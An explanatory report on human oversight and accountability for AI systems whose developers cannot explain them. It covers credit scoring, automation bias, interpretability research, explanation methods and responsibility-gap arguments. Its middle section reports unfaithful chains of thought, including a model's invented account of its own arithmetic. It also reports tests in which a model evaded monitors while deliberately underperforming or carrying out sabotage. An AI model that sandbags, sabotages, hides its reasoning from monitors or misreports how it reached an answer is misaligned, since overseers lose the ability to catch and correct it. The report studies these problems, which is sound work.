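# Human Oversight and Accountability for AI That Its Developers Cannot Fully Explain

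## What developers cannot explain, and what accountability requires

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that at least one person supervises an AI system, usually with the authority to change what the system does or stop its output from taking effect. For example, a radiologist confirms or rejects a program's reading of a scan, a caseworker signs off on a benefit decision, or an officer approves a target. Some laws require such oversight, including Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

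The person in this position must catch the system's errors before they do harm and answer for the decision afterwards to a patient, a court or a regulator. Both jobs look harder under developer-level opacity, the condition in which a system's developers can inspect every part of it but cannot state why it produced a given output.

In this report, the developer is the organisation that built a system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a bank or a hospital. A final human check is a rule or practice under which a person, called the reviewer, must approve or can overturn an output before it takes effect.

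### A points score and a trained network

Credit scoring uses statistics to assign a number to the risk that a borrower will not repay. A traditional scorecard awards points for each item in a person's credit record and adds them up. For the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), staff built a scoring model from the anonymous records of 301,536 people. Its scorecards used 19 of the 312 characteristics available.

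An invented scorecard with three items and a pass mark of 60 shows how a lender can trace a refusal:

| Item | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 35 | 33 | +2 |
| Length of credit history | 5 | 15 | −10 |
| Recent applications for credit | 15 | 14 | +1 |
| Total | 55 | 62 | −7 |

The lender refused this applicant because her credit history is short. With an average score on that item, she would have passed. Lenders in the United States have to make a similar comparison. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official commentary on credit notices, requires the reasons a lender gives for a refusal to be factors it actually scored. One acceptable way to choose them is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people whose total score was at or slightly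 above the pass mark.

This kind of reason explains little. Under the commentary, a lender may cite "age of automobile" even if nobody can see how a car's age relates to repayment, and the lender need not say how or why the item counted against the applicant. The applicant can still check that the record is right or argue that the item should not count.

Suppose the lender replaces the scorecard with a neural network that takes the same items as numbers. The first layer computes weighted sums of these numbers and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. A layer turns its inputs *x* into *h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *W* and *b* hold adjustable numbers called parameters. The next layer does the same to *h*, and so on until the last layer produces a single number, the estimated chance of default. A large network has millions of parameters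 or more, and no person chose their values. Developers start with random values, run past loans through the network, and measure how far its estimates were from what the borrowers did. An algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough rounds, the estimates may be very good.

The developer can print every parameter and repeat the whole calculation for the refused applicant, but the printout will have no line showing how much her short credit history counted. Each item in the scorecard adds its own term to the sum regardless of the others, while the effect of an item in the network depends on all the rest, so a short history may count heavily against one applicant and hardly at all against another. The developer can enter a longer history and see whether the refusal becomes an approval. The result is a post-hoc explanation, meaning one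 computed after the fact, and it may not describe how the network arrived at the output.

### Three kinds of opacity

People who call a system a black box do not always mean the same thing. Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), separated three kinds of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or agency hides how a system works to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it. The second is a lack of technical literacy, where the code is available but most of the people it affects cannot read it. The third is inherent in learned models, whose mathematics runs at a scale and in a form that does not match how humans reason.

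A judge can order a company to hand over a secret formula, and an expert can explain code to a layman. Only inherent opacity is developer-level opacity, and neither remedy does much about it, because the company and the expert cannot explain the output either.

In practice, a single system can involve several kinds of opacity. A vendor may sell a learned model and also refuse to tell the buyer what data went into it or how it performed in tests, though the vendor knows both. Some notorious failures of automated decision-making involved no learned model. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor, includes systems that follow fixed rules. One of its examples is Robodebt, the Australian scheme that compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and often sent out debt notices where the two differed. Such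 a comparison can be explained. The later sections therefore state which kind of opacity each case involved.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, build on Burrell to distinguish systems that are opaque in practice from systems that are opaque in principle. A model is opaque in practice when a competent person could understand it given unlimited time, but it has too many weights to work through, or its developers retrain it every few weeks, before anyone could finish a full review. It is opaque in principle when no human is in a position to understand it, for instance because its layers have no meaning that people can identify. Wood and Rebera hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are both, and they exempt hand-written symbolic programs and some small trained models. The phrase "in principle" is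 stronger than their argument supports, because the category includes cases where humans do not *yet* know the relevant mathematics, and research could change those.

### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum can be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. People often use the word loosely to praise good government, but Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough to test whether a given European official or agency was accountable.

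The actor usually begins by telling the forum what it did and, especially after a failure, explaining and justifying it. The forum then questions whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences, from a fine to a ruined reputation. Scholars have disputed whether the definition of accountability should include possible sanctions. Bovens thinks it should, since without them the actor is only volunteering information. He also thinks transparency is not enough, because publishing information does not oblige any particular body to scrutinise it. For example, a lender would not become more accountable by posting all its network's parameters online.

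Suppose the refused applicant complains to an ombudsman. The lender can report what data it held on her, what number the network produced and how often the network has been wrong in the past. But when the ombudsman asks why the network rated her a bad risk, nobody can say, so the lender cannot explain or justify the decision. Questioning is also weakened, because the ombudsman cannot tell whether the number rests on a sound pattern or on an accident of the training data. Judgement and consequences remain possible. A regulator can fine a lender without understanding its network, but it then has less information on which to base its judgement.

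Bovens's definition, however, concerns the actor's conduct, and the lender did more than refuse one loan. It chose the network, tested it or failed to, set the cut-off and decided how to handle complaints. It can give reasons for all of this, and a forum can find those reasons bad. The lender therefore remains largely accountable for its decision to use the system, even though the developers' inability to explain the network prevents accountability for the individual output.

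A final human check makes a decision explainable only if the reviewer has her own reasons for it. A loan officer can explain a refusal if she read the file and reached the same conclusion as the model, but if she agreed because the score was low, she has no explanation beyond the score.

Responsibility has at least three senses. Someone is causally responsible for an outcome if their act or omission helped to bring it about. Moral responsibility, the kind that makes blame fair, also requires that the person understood the situation well enough and was in control of what they did. Legal responsibility is what the law in a given place assigns to a given role, and it can fall on a party that did nothing blameworthy, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake. The officer who approved the refusal with little scrutiny is causally responsible for it. Whether she deserves blame depends on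 what she could have known, and the bank may be legally responsible instead of her. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when harm has been done and nobody meets the conditions for being responsible.

People who act as reviewers seem to be sensitive to the same conditions. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system in a scenario that ended with a drone crash. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The experiment measured how overseers see themselves, so it cannot settle whether they are right.

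### Approving, monitoring and deciding on use

Forms of human oversight differ greatly in how much power they give a person. Wood and Rebera use "human in the loop" to mean that the system cannot complete its task until a person approves the next step. With a human on the loop, the system runs freely while a person watches and can intervene. Approval before each decision is by definition a final human check, but monitoring is one only if the person can step in before the output takes effect.

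A hospital board, a minister or a regulator can also control whether a system is used at all, by refusing to introduce it, restricting it to certain cases or withdrawing it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, note that institutions as well as individuals can exercise oversight, and that it can take place at design time, at run time or at a later inspection.

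The EDPS regards supervision of the running system as the most consequential form of oversight, since a person can still intervene before harm occurs. That is right for catching a particular error, but control over how the system is used has an advantage when someone must later answer for what happened, because the people who exercise that control can give their reasons even when the model is opaque.

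An example from Wood and Rebera shows how human approval can catch an opaque program's errors. Security staff use the program to flag possible threats in video, and it flags an unarmed man. A staff member checks the footage, sees no weapon and takes it no further. The staff member could do this without knowing why the program made the error, but needed the footage as evidence separate from the program. If the same program were inside an autonomous weapon that had flown beyond the range of its operator's connection, nobody could halt the attack.

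A loan officer cannot check a network's forecast that an applicant will default, because the outcome depends on the next few years. She can only compare the forecast with her own. A final human check is therefore a much weaker safeguard for predictions of this kind than for claims the reviewer can verify directly.

### Conditions for effective oversight

The most developed account of when oversight works comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a team from computer science, philosophy, psychology and law. They take the main purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk and argue that a person is effective at it if and only if four conditions hold:

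- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button, or an objection that the organisation ignores by default, is only a "pseudo-option".
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep defeats this, and so does a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
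- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone concerned. A racist who supervises a university's admissions software and overturns high rankings for people of colour may meet the other conditions and still fails this one.

The EDPS adopts these conditions and gives examples. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, graded pupils by algorithm in 2020, its external advisory group lacked causal power because it could not alter how the algorithm was applied. Robodebt's staff could in theory have overridden the notices, but their managers rewarded volume, so the staff lacked the right intentions. The EDPS adds that individual reviewers should not bear sole responsibility for meeting the conditions. That seems fair, since working stop buttons and reasonable workloads depend on the employer.

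Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If they are right, the reviewer's two jobs, catching bad outputs and taking the blame for those she misses, largely depend on the same conditions. If a deployer relies on a reviewer who does not know enough to recognize bad outputs, she will not reliably catch them, and it would be unfair to blame her for missing them.

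How much knowledge is "sufficient" varies with the context, and the team deliberately leaves it vague. They also warn against treating their definition of responsibility as a legal one, so a court could still find against a reviewer whom they would excuse. A reviewer may still have epistemic access even when developers cannot fully explain the system. Explanations of the model can help provide it, as can training, expertise in the field, and forming a view before seeing the system's output.

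Holding reviewers accountable can help or hurt oversight. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who expect to explain their decisions may pay closer attention. But if reviewers must file a report whenever they override the system's output, they may let a doubtful output stand. The EDPS describes a similar problem in Poland's job centres, where some local managers who feared scrutiny from above discouraged or barred staff from overriding a program that sorted unemployed people into categories.

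### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with power, time and good intentions tends to rely on the system. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem the system fails to flag (an error of omission).

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, produced both errors in one experiment. They asked 120 Australian medical students to prescribe drugs for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each case included one drug that the patient must not receive. In some cases the software gave no alerts, and the students knew it. In others it gave correct alerts, and in the rest it failed to flag the dangerous drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one.

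Without the software's help, students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of cases. Correct alerts reduced this to 8.3%. When the software failed to give a needed alert, students made more errors of omission than they did without help, missing the drug in 77.8% of cases. False alarms led to errors of commission, with students withholding the safe drug in 64.3% of cases, compared with 7.4% without help.

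Practising doctors might do better than students, but the researchers had told these students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check. Opacity was not the obstacle either, since each alert explained the supposed problem and the students could open a standard drug reference from the same screen.

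## Studies of the models: how much can their developers explain?

The invented example assumed that the lender's network was opaque. Developers of real systems have begun to look for the reasons behind their systems' outputs, and for some outputs they have found a good part of them. Much of this research concerns large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Several of the most detailed studies come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its researchers have full access to the system, and their employer has a commercial interest in it, but they do not claim to understand it. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a post about two of its papers, Anthropic wrote that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

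### Tracing an output through the model

Neurons are the units in a network that hold the numbers between input and output. A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, so researchers cannot explain a network by working out what each neuron stands for. They suspect that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept over many neurons.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get round the problem by training a second network to stand in for part of the first. The second network learns to reproduce the output of certain layers while keeping as few of its own units active as possible. Training minimises

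‖*ŷ* − *y*‖² + *λ* × (a penalty that grows with the number and strength of active units),

where *y* is the original layer's output, *ŷ* is the copy's attempt at it, and *λ* sets how much accuracy the copy gives up for the sake of simplicity. The researchers call the copy's units features. Only about a hundred are active at each token, so a person can read the texts that activate a given feature and label it "Texas", say, or "ends in 5". For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, the team trained a copy with 30 million features.

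The researchers then link the features into a graph for one prompt. The influence of one feature on another is *a* × *w*, where *a* is how active the first feature is on this prompt and *w* is the strength of the connection between them. The influences arriving at a feature add up to its total input, so within a single prompt, researchers can read them like points on the scorecard. To make the influences add up this way, the researchers have to hold fixed the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on. The graph therefore shows what information moved from one place to another but not why it moved.

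Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links. An algorithm removes the least influential parts, which typically cuts the number of features by a factor of ten and the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links may remain, and researchers group related features by hand.

The graph describes the copy, and the original might work differently. Researchers therefore test the graph by suppressing or boosting a group of features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a weaker path directly from Dallas to Austin. When the team replaced the "Texas" features with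 "California" features, the model answered Sacramento. The prompt never mentions Texas, so this is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step.

### A sum and a diagnosis

The same team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the size of the answer, roughly 92. Another calculated its last digit, 5, from the final 6 and 9. The two results together gave 95.

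The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school, but the graph showed no such steps. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. The mismatch would be hard for a reviewer to spot, because the method the model described is valid and gives the right answer.

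A trace could help a doctor see which diagnosis lay behind a model's suggestion. In one example, the prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model answered "visual disturbances". The graph showed that features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the word did not appear in the prompt. The pregnancy activated them most strongly, followed by the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits the gallbladder disorders it had also represented.

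This was a textbook case, and the researchers warn against trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert. In another case, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model sensibly suggested asking about chest pain. But the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model was comparing diagnoses.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are the successes, and they believe even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The graphs also rely on a rough copy of the model. On a small test model, Ameisen and colleagues found that their largest copy chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. Adding correction terms makes the two match exactly on a given prompt, but nobody can interpret those terms.

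The method's success in a quarter of cases refutes the claim that nobody can ever explain a large model's output, and it counts against Wood and Rebera's view that such models are opaque in principle. But it is not enough for accountability in ordinary use. A patient who wants to know why a system was wrong about her needs an explanation of that output, and three times in four the method may provide none. When it works, a trained researcher needs an hour or two to get the overall picture and longer to check it, which is more time than any hospital or bank could spend on each decision.

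A study that finds no problem in a model is also weak evidence that the model has none. Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method would quite likely miss the computation that matters most for safety.

### The part a model can report

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a different tool in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer of a model, they measured how a small change in its activity alters the final layer at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts. They can use these averages to turn the layer's activity at any moment into a list of the words it makes the model more likely to produce, then or later. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "soccer" ranked high on the list before the model answered. They swapped the pattern for soccer with the one for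 rugby, and the model answered "Rugby".

The representations the tool finds account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity, but they have a disproportionately large effect on what the model reports. The team split the model's internal representation of various concepts into the part the tool can read and the rest. Swapping the readable part for another concept's brought the new concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, although that part held only 6–7% of the variation. Swapping the rest did so in 5% of trials.

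These figures measure variation, not reasoning, so they do not mean that a model can report a tenth of its reasons. In a smaller but more informative experiment, the team gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked to continue the passage, the model supplied an adjective, but no word for "adjective" appeared in the readout. When asked which part of speech came next, the model answered correctly and the word did appear. The grammatical fact guided the output in both cases, but only in the second was it in the part that the model draws on for its reports. Something similar may explain the invented account of carrying the 1.

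The tool recognises only concepts that match a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the finding to the way the human brain adjusts a person's posture without the person noticing. The comparison is fair up to a point, because people also describe much of their own thinking inaccurately. A doctor's account of a diagnosis, for example, may leave out what really prompted it.

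### Does the written reasoning mention what mattered?

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If these steps were a complete record of how the model reached its answer, researchers would not need to trace its internal computation. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful when it includes the factors that influenced the answer.

In 2025, an Anthropic team led by Chen tested whether models' chains of thought mention what influenced their answers. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the team took multiple-choice questions from two standard tests and added a hint pointing to one of the answers. There were six types of hint, including a user's own suggestion and information in the prompt's metadata. If a model switched its answer when the hint appeared, the hint had influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the chain of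 thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not a sign that an explanation is complete. Chen's team also studied models that had been rewarded in training for exploiting hints. These models used the hints more and mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

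The strength of this design is that the researchers know one cause of the answer because they put it there. Young tested the same six types of hint on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did. This suggests that unfaithful reasoning is not a fixed property of the technology and that developers may be able to reduce it.

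A keyword search of Young's results found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A final answer is short and leaves out most things, so these numbers can't establish Young's conclusion that models recognise the influence and suppress it. Whatever the reason, a caseworker who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because Young found in related work that three methods of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

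Planted hints are artificial, and a bank's loan files don't contain them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary prompts. For instance, it checked whether a model gave the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers, and justified each with a different argument. Models that reason at length did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

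An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful to a monitor, whether a person or another program, because the monitor needs only some sign when the model is doing something it should not, rather than every cause of an output. Young notes that researchers have defended written reasoning on this ground. The 25% figure therefore does not measure how often monitoring fails. The omissions are a bigger problem when a reviewer has to answer for a decision, because the reviewer cannot give a reason that the text left out.

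OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests it escaped detection when it deliberately underperformed or carried out sabotage tasks.

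These results came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so they show what Astra can do, not what it does in normal use. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides messages inside innocent-looking text. It also found that Astra behaved better overall, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That comparison is less reassuring because it is unclear whether the flags depended on reading the chain of thought. If they did, a less revealing chain would also produce fewer flags.

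Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers had already co-written a 2025 paper describing this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile". According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that runs the model's internal activity through the same layers repeatedly, so that more of the work can happen without written words. The safety experts Fortune interviewed did not necessarily think this had made Astra harder to monitor, but they feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until no human could follow the reasoning at all.

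If they are right, developers' inability to explain their models is partly the result of a design decision. A developer can at least explain why it chose an architecture that leaves less for people to read.

### Dividing a score among its factors

The systems that score people for loans or medical risk often write no reasoning at all. Their developers may use feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the output. (A "feature" here is an input such as income, not one of the internal units that researchers trace.)

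One popular method uses Shapley values, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who devised them to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. The method adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and measures how much each one raises the score. A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders.

Suppose a lender's risk score depends on two factors, a short credit history and several recent applications for credit. The score is 0 with neither factor, 10 with either alone and 50 with both. If the short history is counted first, it adds 10. If it is counted second, it raises the score from 10 to 50, adding 40. The average is 25. The same calculation gives 25 for the recent applications, and the two values add up to the full 50.

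Now compare a system in which the factors simply add:

| Factors present | Score when the combination matters | Score when the factors simply add |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Short history only | 10 | 25 |
| Recent applications only | 10 | 25 |
| Both | 50 | 50 |
| Shapley value of each factor | 25 | 25 |

The two systems work differently but produce identical explanations. An applicant who reads that her recent applications account for 25 points might expect to save 25 points by waiting until they drop off her record. She would in the additive system, but in the other she would save 40, because her short history does little harm by itself. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that most of the effect comes from combining recent applications with a short history.

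A developer could report the effect of the combination separately. Here it is 50 − 10 − 10 = 30, the part of the score that neither factor produces alone. But a model with 19 inputs, the number in the Federal Reserve's scorecards, has 171 pairs, plus all the groups of three or more. A list of every combination would be about as hard to read as the model.

### Using a model that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for abandoning such explanations. She reasons that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly could replace it, so any explanation worth adding must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which people those are.

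An explanation can also match a model's outputs but misdescribe how the model reached them. In Rudin's example, a model uses age and criminal record, but not race, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Because age and criminal record are correlated with race in American data, an explanation that uses race could match most of the predictions and still be wrong about how the model works. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a network relied on, can look essentially the same for very different labels. Rudin shows this with two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute".

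Rudin proposes using interpretable models from the start, meaning models simple enough in form for people in the field to follow. She rejects the common assumption that such models are less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful data such as ages, debts and past convictions. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. The team gained much more by reading the models to find and correct errors in the data.

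Her best-known comparison involves COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. It takes more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS searched data from Broward County, Florida, for the best short list of rules, counting each additional rule as a cost. It found three. Predict an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
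- anyone with more than three.

Otherwise predict none. On the Broward County data the two had similar error rates.

This result concerns secrecy. COMPAS is not a learned model, and Rudin notes that its documentation suggests people could understand it if the company disclosed it. The comparison shows that courts did not need a secret formula. The evidence from the electrical grid and similar prediction problems is more directly relevant to learned models.

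Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model when an interpretable one performs equally well. Sellers could then be held accountable for offering an opaque model anyway. A milder version would require them to report how well the best interpretable model performed. Under either rule, a lender that used a neural network would have to show what its customers gained in exchange for not knowing the reasons for its decisions. If the network predicted barely more defaults than an interpretable scorecard, the lender would struggle to defend using it.

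The argument applies only where an interpretable model can replace an opaque one. Rudin, who had worked in criminal justice, healthcare, energy and financial risk, wrote that she had never come across a high-stakes application that needed a fully opaque model. She concedes that deep learning greatly improved image recognition and that interpretability is much harder to define there, though she thinks parts of such models can be made interpretable without losing accuracy. Open-ended language tasks have no such substitute, because nobody has written a set of rules that a person can follow and that summarises a patient's notes or answers unexpected questions as well as a large language model does.

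Even there, someone decides which tasks to give the model. A welfare office might use a language model to transcribe an interview but still apply published rules to decide on the benefit. If the office lets the model decide, it cannot use the lack of interpretable language models as an excuse, because the decision did not require a language model.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Another response to opacity, used in medicine, is to test thoroughly whether something works without requiring an explanation of how. A randomised trial can establish that a treatment helps even when no one knows why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone understood how it worked. They have also prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for decades, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

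Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. Defenders of opaque medical software conclude that it should be judged by its measured accuracy. If a hospital rejects a more accurate program because nobody can explain it, some patients will go undiagnosed. On this view, regulators should instead limit each program to tasks on which it has been shown to be accurate, and hospitals should keep checking it.

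A well-known case about pneumonia tests both positions. A neural network predicted deaths more accurately than the alternatives, but researchers found that it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive. A doctor who used the score to decide who could safely go home would have put them in danger. The researchers chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct. Defenders of opaque models reply that the prediction was right for patients receiving normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who could go without that care. They add that people also make mistakes with readable models, because they take the patterns for causes. That is true, but people have to notice a pattern before they can ask what it means, and it is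 much easier to notice in a readable model.

The comparison with drugs is weaker when the conditions of use change. Aspirin acts on human bodies, which are much the same from one year to the next, whereas a diagnostic network also depends on a hospital's scanners and record-keeping. Rudin describes one that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images, which identified the type of machine and not the state of the patient's lungs. Such a network could do well in a trial and fail when the hospital buys new equipment. Drug trials have a milder form of the problem, because the people who enrol often differ from the patients doctors later treat. The remedy in both cases is to test again in the new setting. This works when results can be checked quickly, as when a biopsy follows a scan, but poorly when checking them takes years.

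The comparison with aspirin is weaker still when the model changes. A tablet of aspirin contains the same molecule as it did at the time of the trial, but developers retrain some models every few weeks, as Wood and Rebera pointed out. Lindsey and colleagues mention a study of clinical reasoning in which GPT-4's performance varied substantially from one version to another. A trial of one version is therefore only indirect evidence about the next. A hospital can insist on a fixed version and miss the improvements, or it can pay for a new trial with each update.

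The argument from medicine is therefore strongest for a fixed program with one narrow task, such as detecting a particular eye disease in photographs of the retina. It is weak for a general chatbot, which accepts so many different questions that nobody could run all the necessary trials. Accuracy on a test also does not guarantee benefit to patients, because a doctor decides whether to act on the program's output. A less accurate program might produce better results if doctors could tell when to distrust it, but controlled experiments are needed to find out whether explanations help reviewers do this.

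Where trials exist, a doctor can justify prescribing lithium by saying that it helped similar patients in those trials, even though she cannot explain how the drug works. A doctor who relied on a well-tested program could give the same justification. The loan officer is in a worse position. If lithium does not help, the doctor will probably find out and can try something else, but a lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid, so its records contain no evidence that the refusal was a mistake. The applicant's best chance of exposing the mistake is to challenge the reasons for the refusal, which she cannot do if she is told only the network's average accuracy.

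## The philosophical argument that no one is responsible, and its critics

Suppose a hospital uses a trained network to screen chest scans. The network marks one scan as clear, and a radiologist agrees and signs the report. A year later another doctor finds a tumour that had already appeared on the scan as a faint shadow. The developer had tested the network and warned the hospital that it misses some tumours, but nobody at the company can explain why it missed this one. Unlike the refused loan applicant, this patient knows there was a mistake, and she wants to know who is to blame. Some philosophers think that in cases like hers, nobody may be to blame.

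### Matthias's argument

If a man burns down his house with a candle, it is his fault, but if the candle explodes, it is the manufacturer's. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, explains this division by who has control. By stating in a manual what a machine will do, a manufacturer hands control to the operator, who accepts responsibility by switching the machine on. He argues that learning machines break this arrangement, because their makers cannot say in advance what they will do. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

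1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. The makers of a learning system cannot predict or control its particular outputs.
3. The people who use it cannot do so either.
4. Therefore, when a particular output causes harm, no one is responsible for it.

Matthias supports the second premise with a short history of programming. Someone who writes every line of a program can explain how it works and correct it, while someone who trains a neural network has to test it to find out what it has learned. If the network keeps learning in use, the test results go out of date. One of his examples is an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall in the long run, but it has to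 allow mistakes while the system learns by trial and error.

Only part of this concerns a developer's inability to explain its own system. Suppose the hospital's network stopped learning before the hospital bought it, and so always gives the same result for the same scan. The developer could have discovered the error by running this patient's scan, but did not have it. Opacity made the error harder to foresee. The developer could not read a general rule from the network, such as a tendency to miss faint shadows behind the ribs, so it had to rely on the scans in its test set.

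The third premise is weaker. Matthias discusses a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, intended for places without an experienced pathologist. In a footnote he dismisses the idea that a human expert should check its diagnoses, arguing that nobody would need the program if an expert were available. But hospitals with radiologists also have reasons to use such programs, for example to save time or to find what tired doctors overlook.

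Whether the third premise holds for the radiologist depends on what she could have seen. If a careful reader would have noticed the shadow, she had the evidence and the power to reject the result, so she bears some responsibility and there is no gap. But if the shadow was too faint for any human reader, and the hospital bought the network because it usually finds such tumours, she had no grounds for disagreeing with it. This is closer to the cases where Matthias thinks supervision is impossible because the machine has better information than its supervisor.

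### Sparrow's argument about weapons

The conclusion also assumes that the machine itself cannot be responsible. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, defends that assumption and turns the argument into a case against autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. He then considers who should stand trial:

- The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people. And if the weapon really makes its own choices, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
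- The officer who sent it accepted some risk, as an officer does when firing artillery. But the more the weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame him for its choices.
- The machine cannot suffer in a way that would make anything done to it count as punishment.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act for themselves but are not fully responsible, and whose commanders do not fully control them. He adds a premise that Matthias does not use, that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He allows for accidents, but concludes that it is wrong to use a weapon if typically nobody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

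Sparrow's argument depends on machines making their own choices, but not on their being opaque. He stipulates that the aircraft had reasons, such as the burden of guarding prisoners, and his conclusion would be the same if engineers could read those reasons from its memory. He accepted that the weapons of 2007 were more like artillery. Wood and Rebera say that machines never decide or choose, and only execute processes. If they are right, a weapon is never comparable to a child soldier, and the officer remains much closer to someone who fires a gun with a known error.

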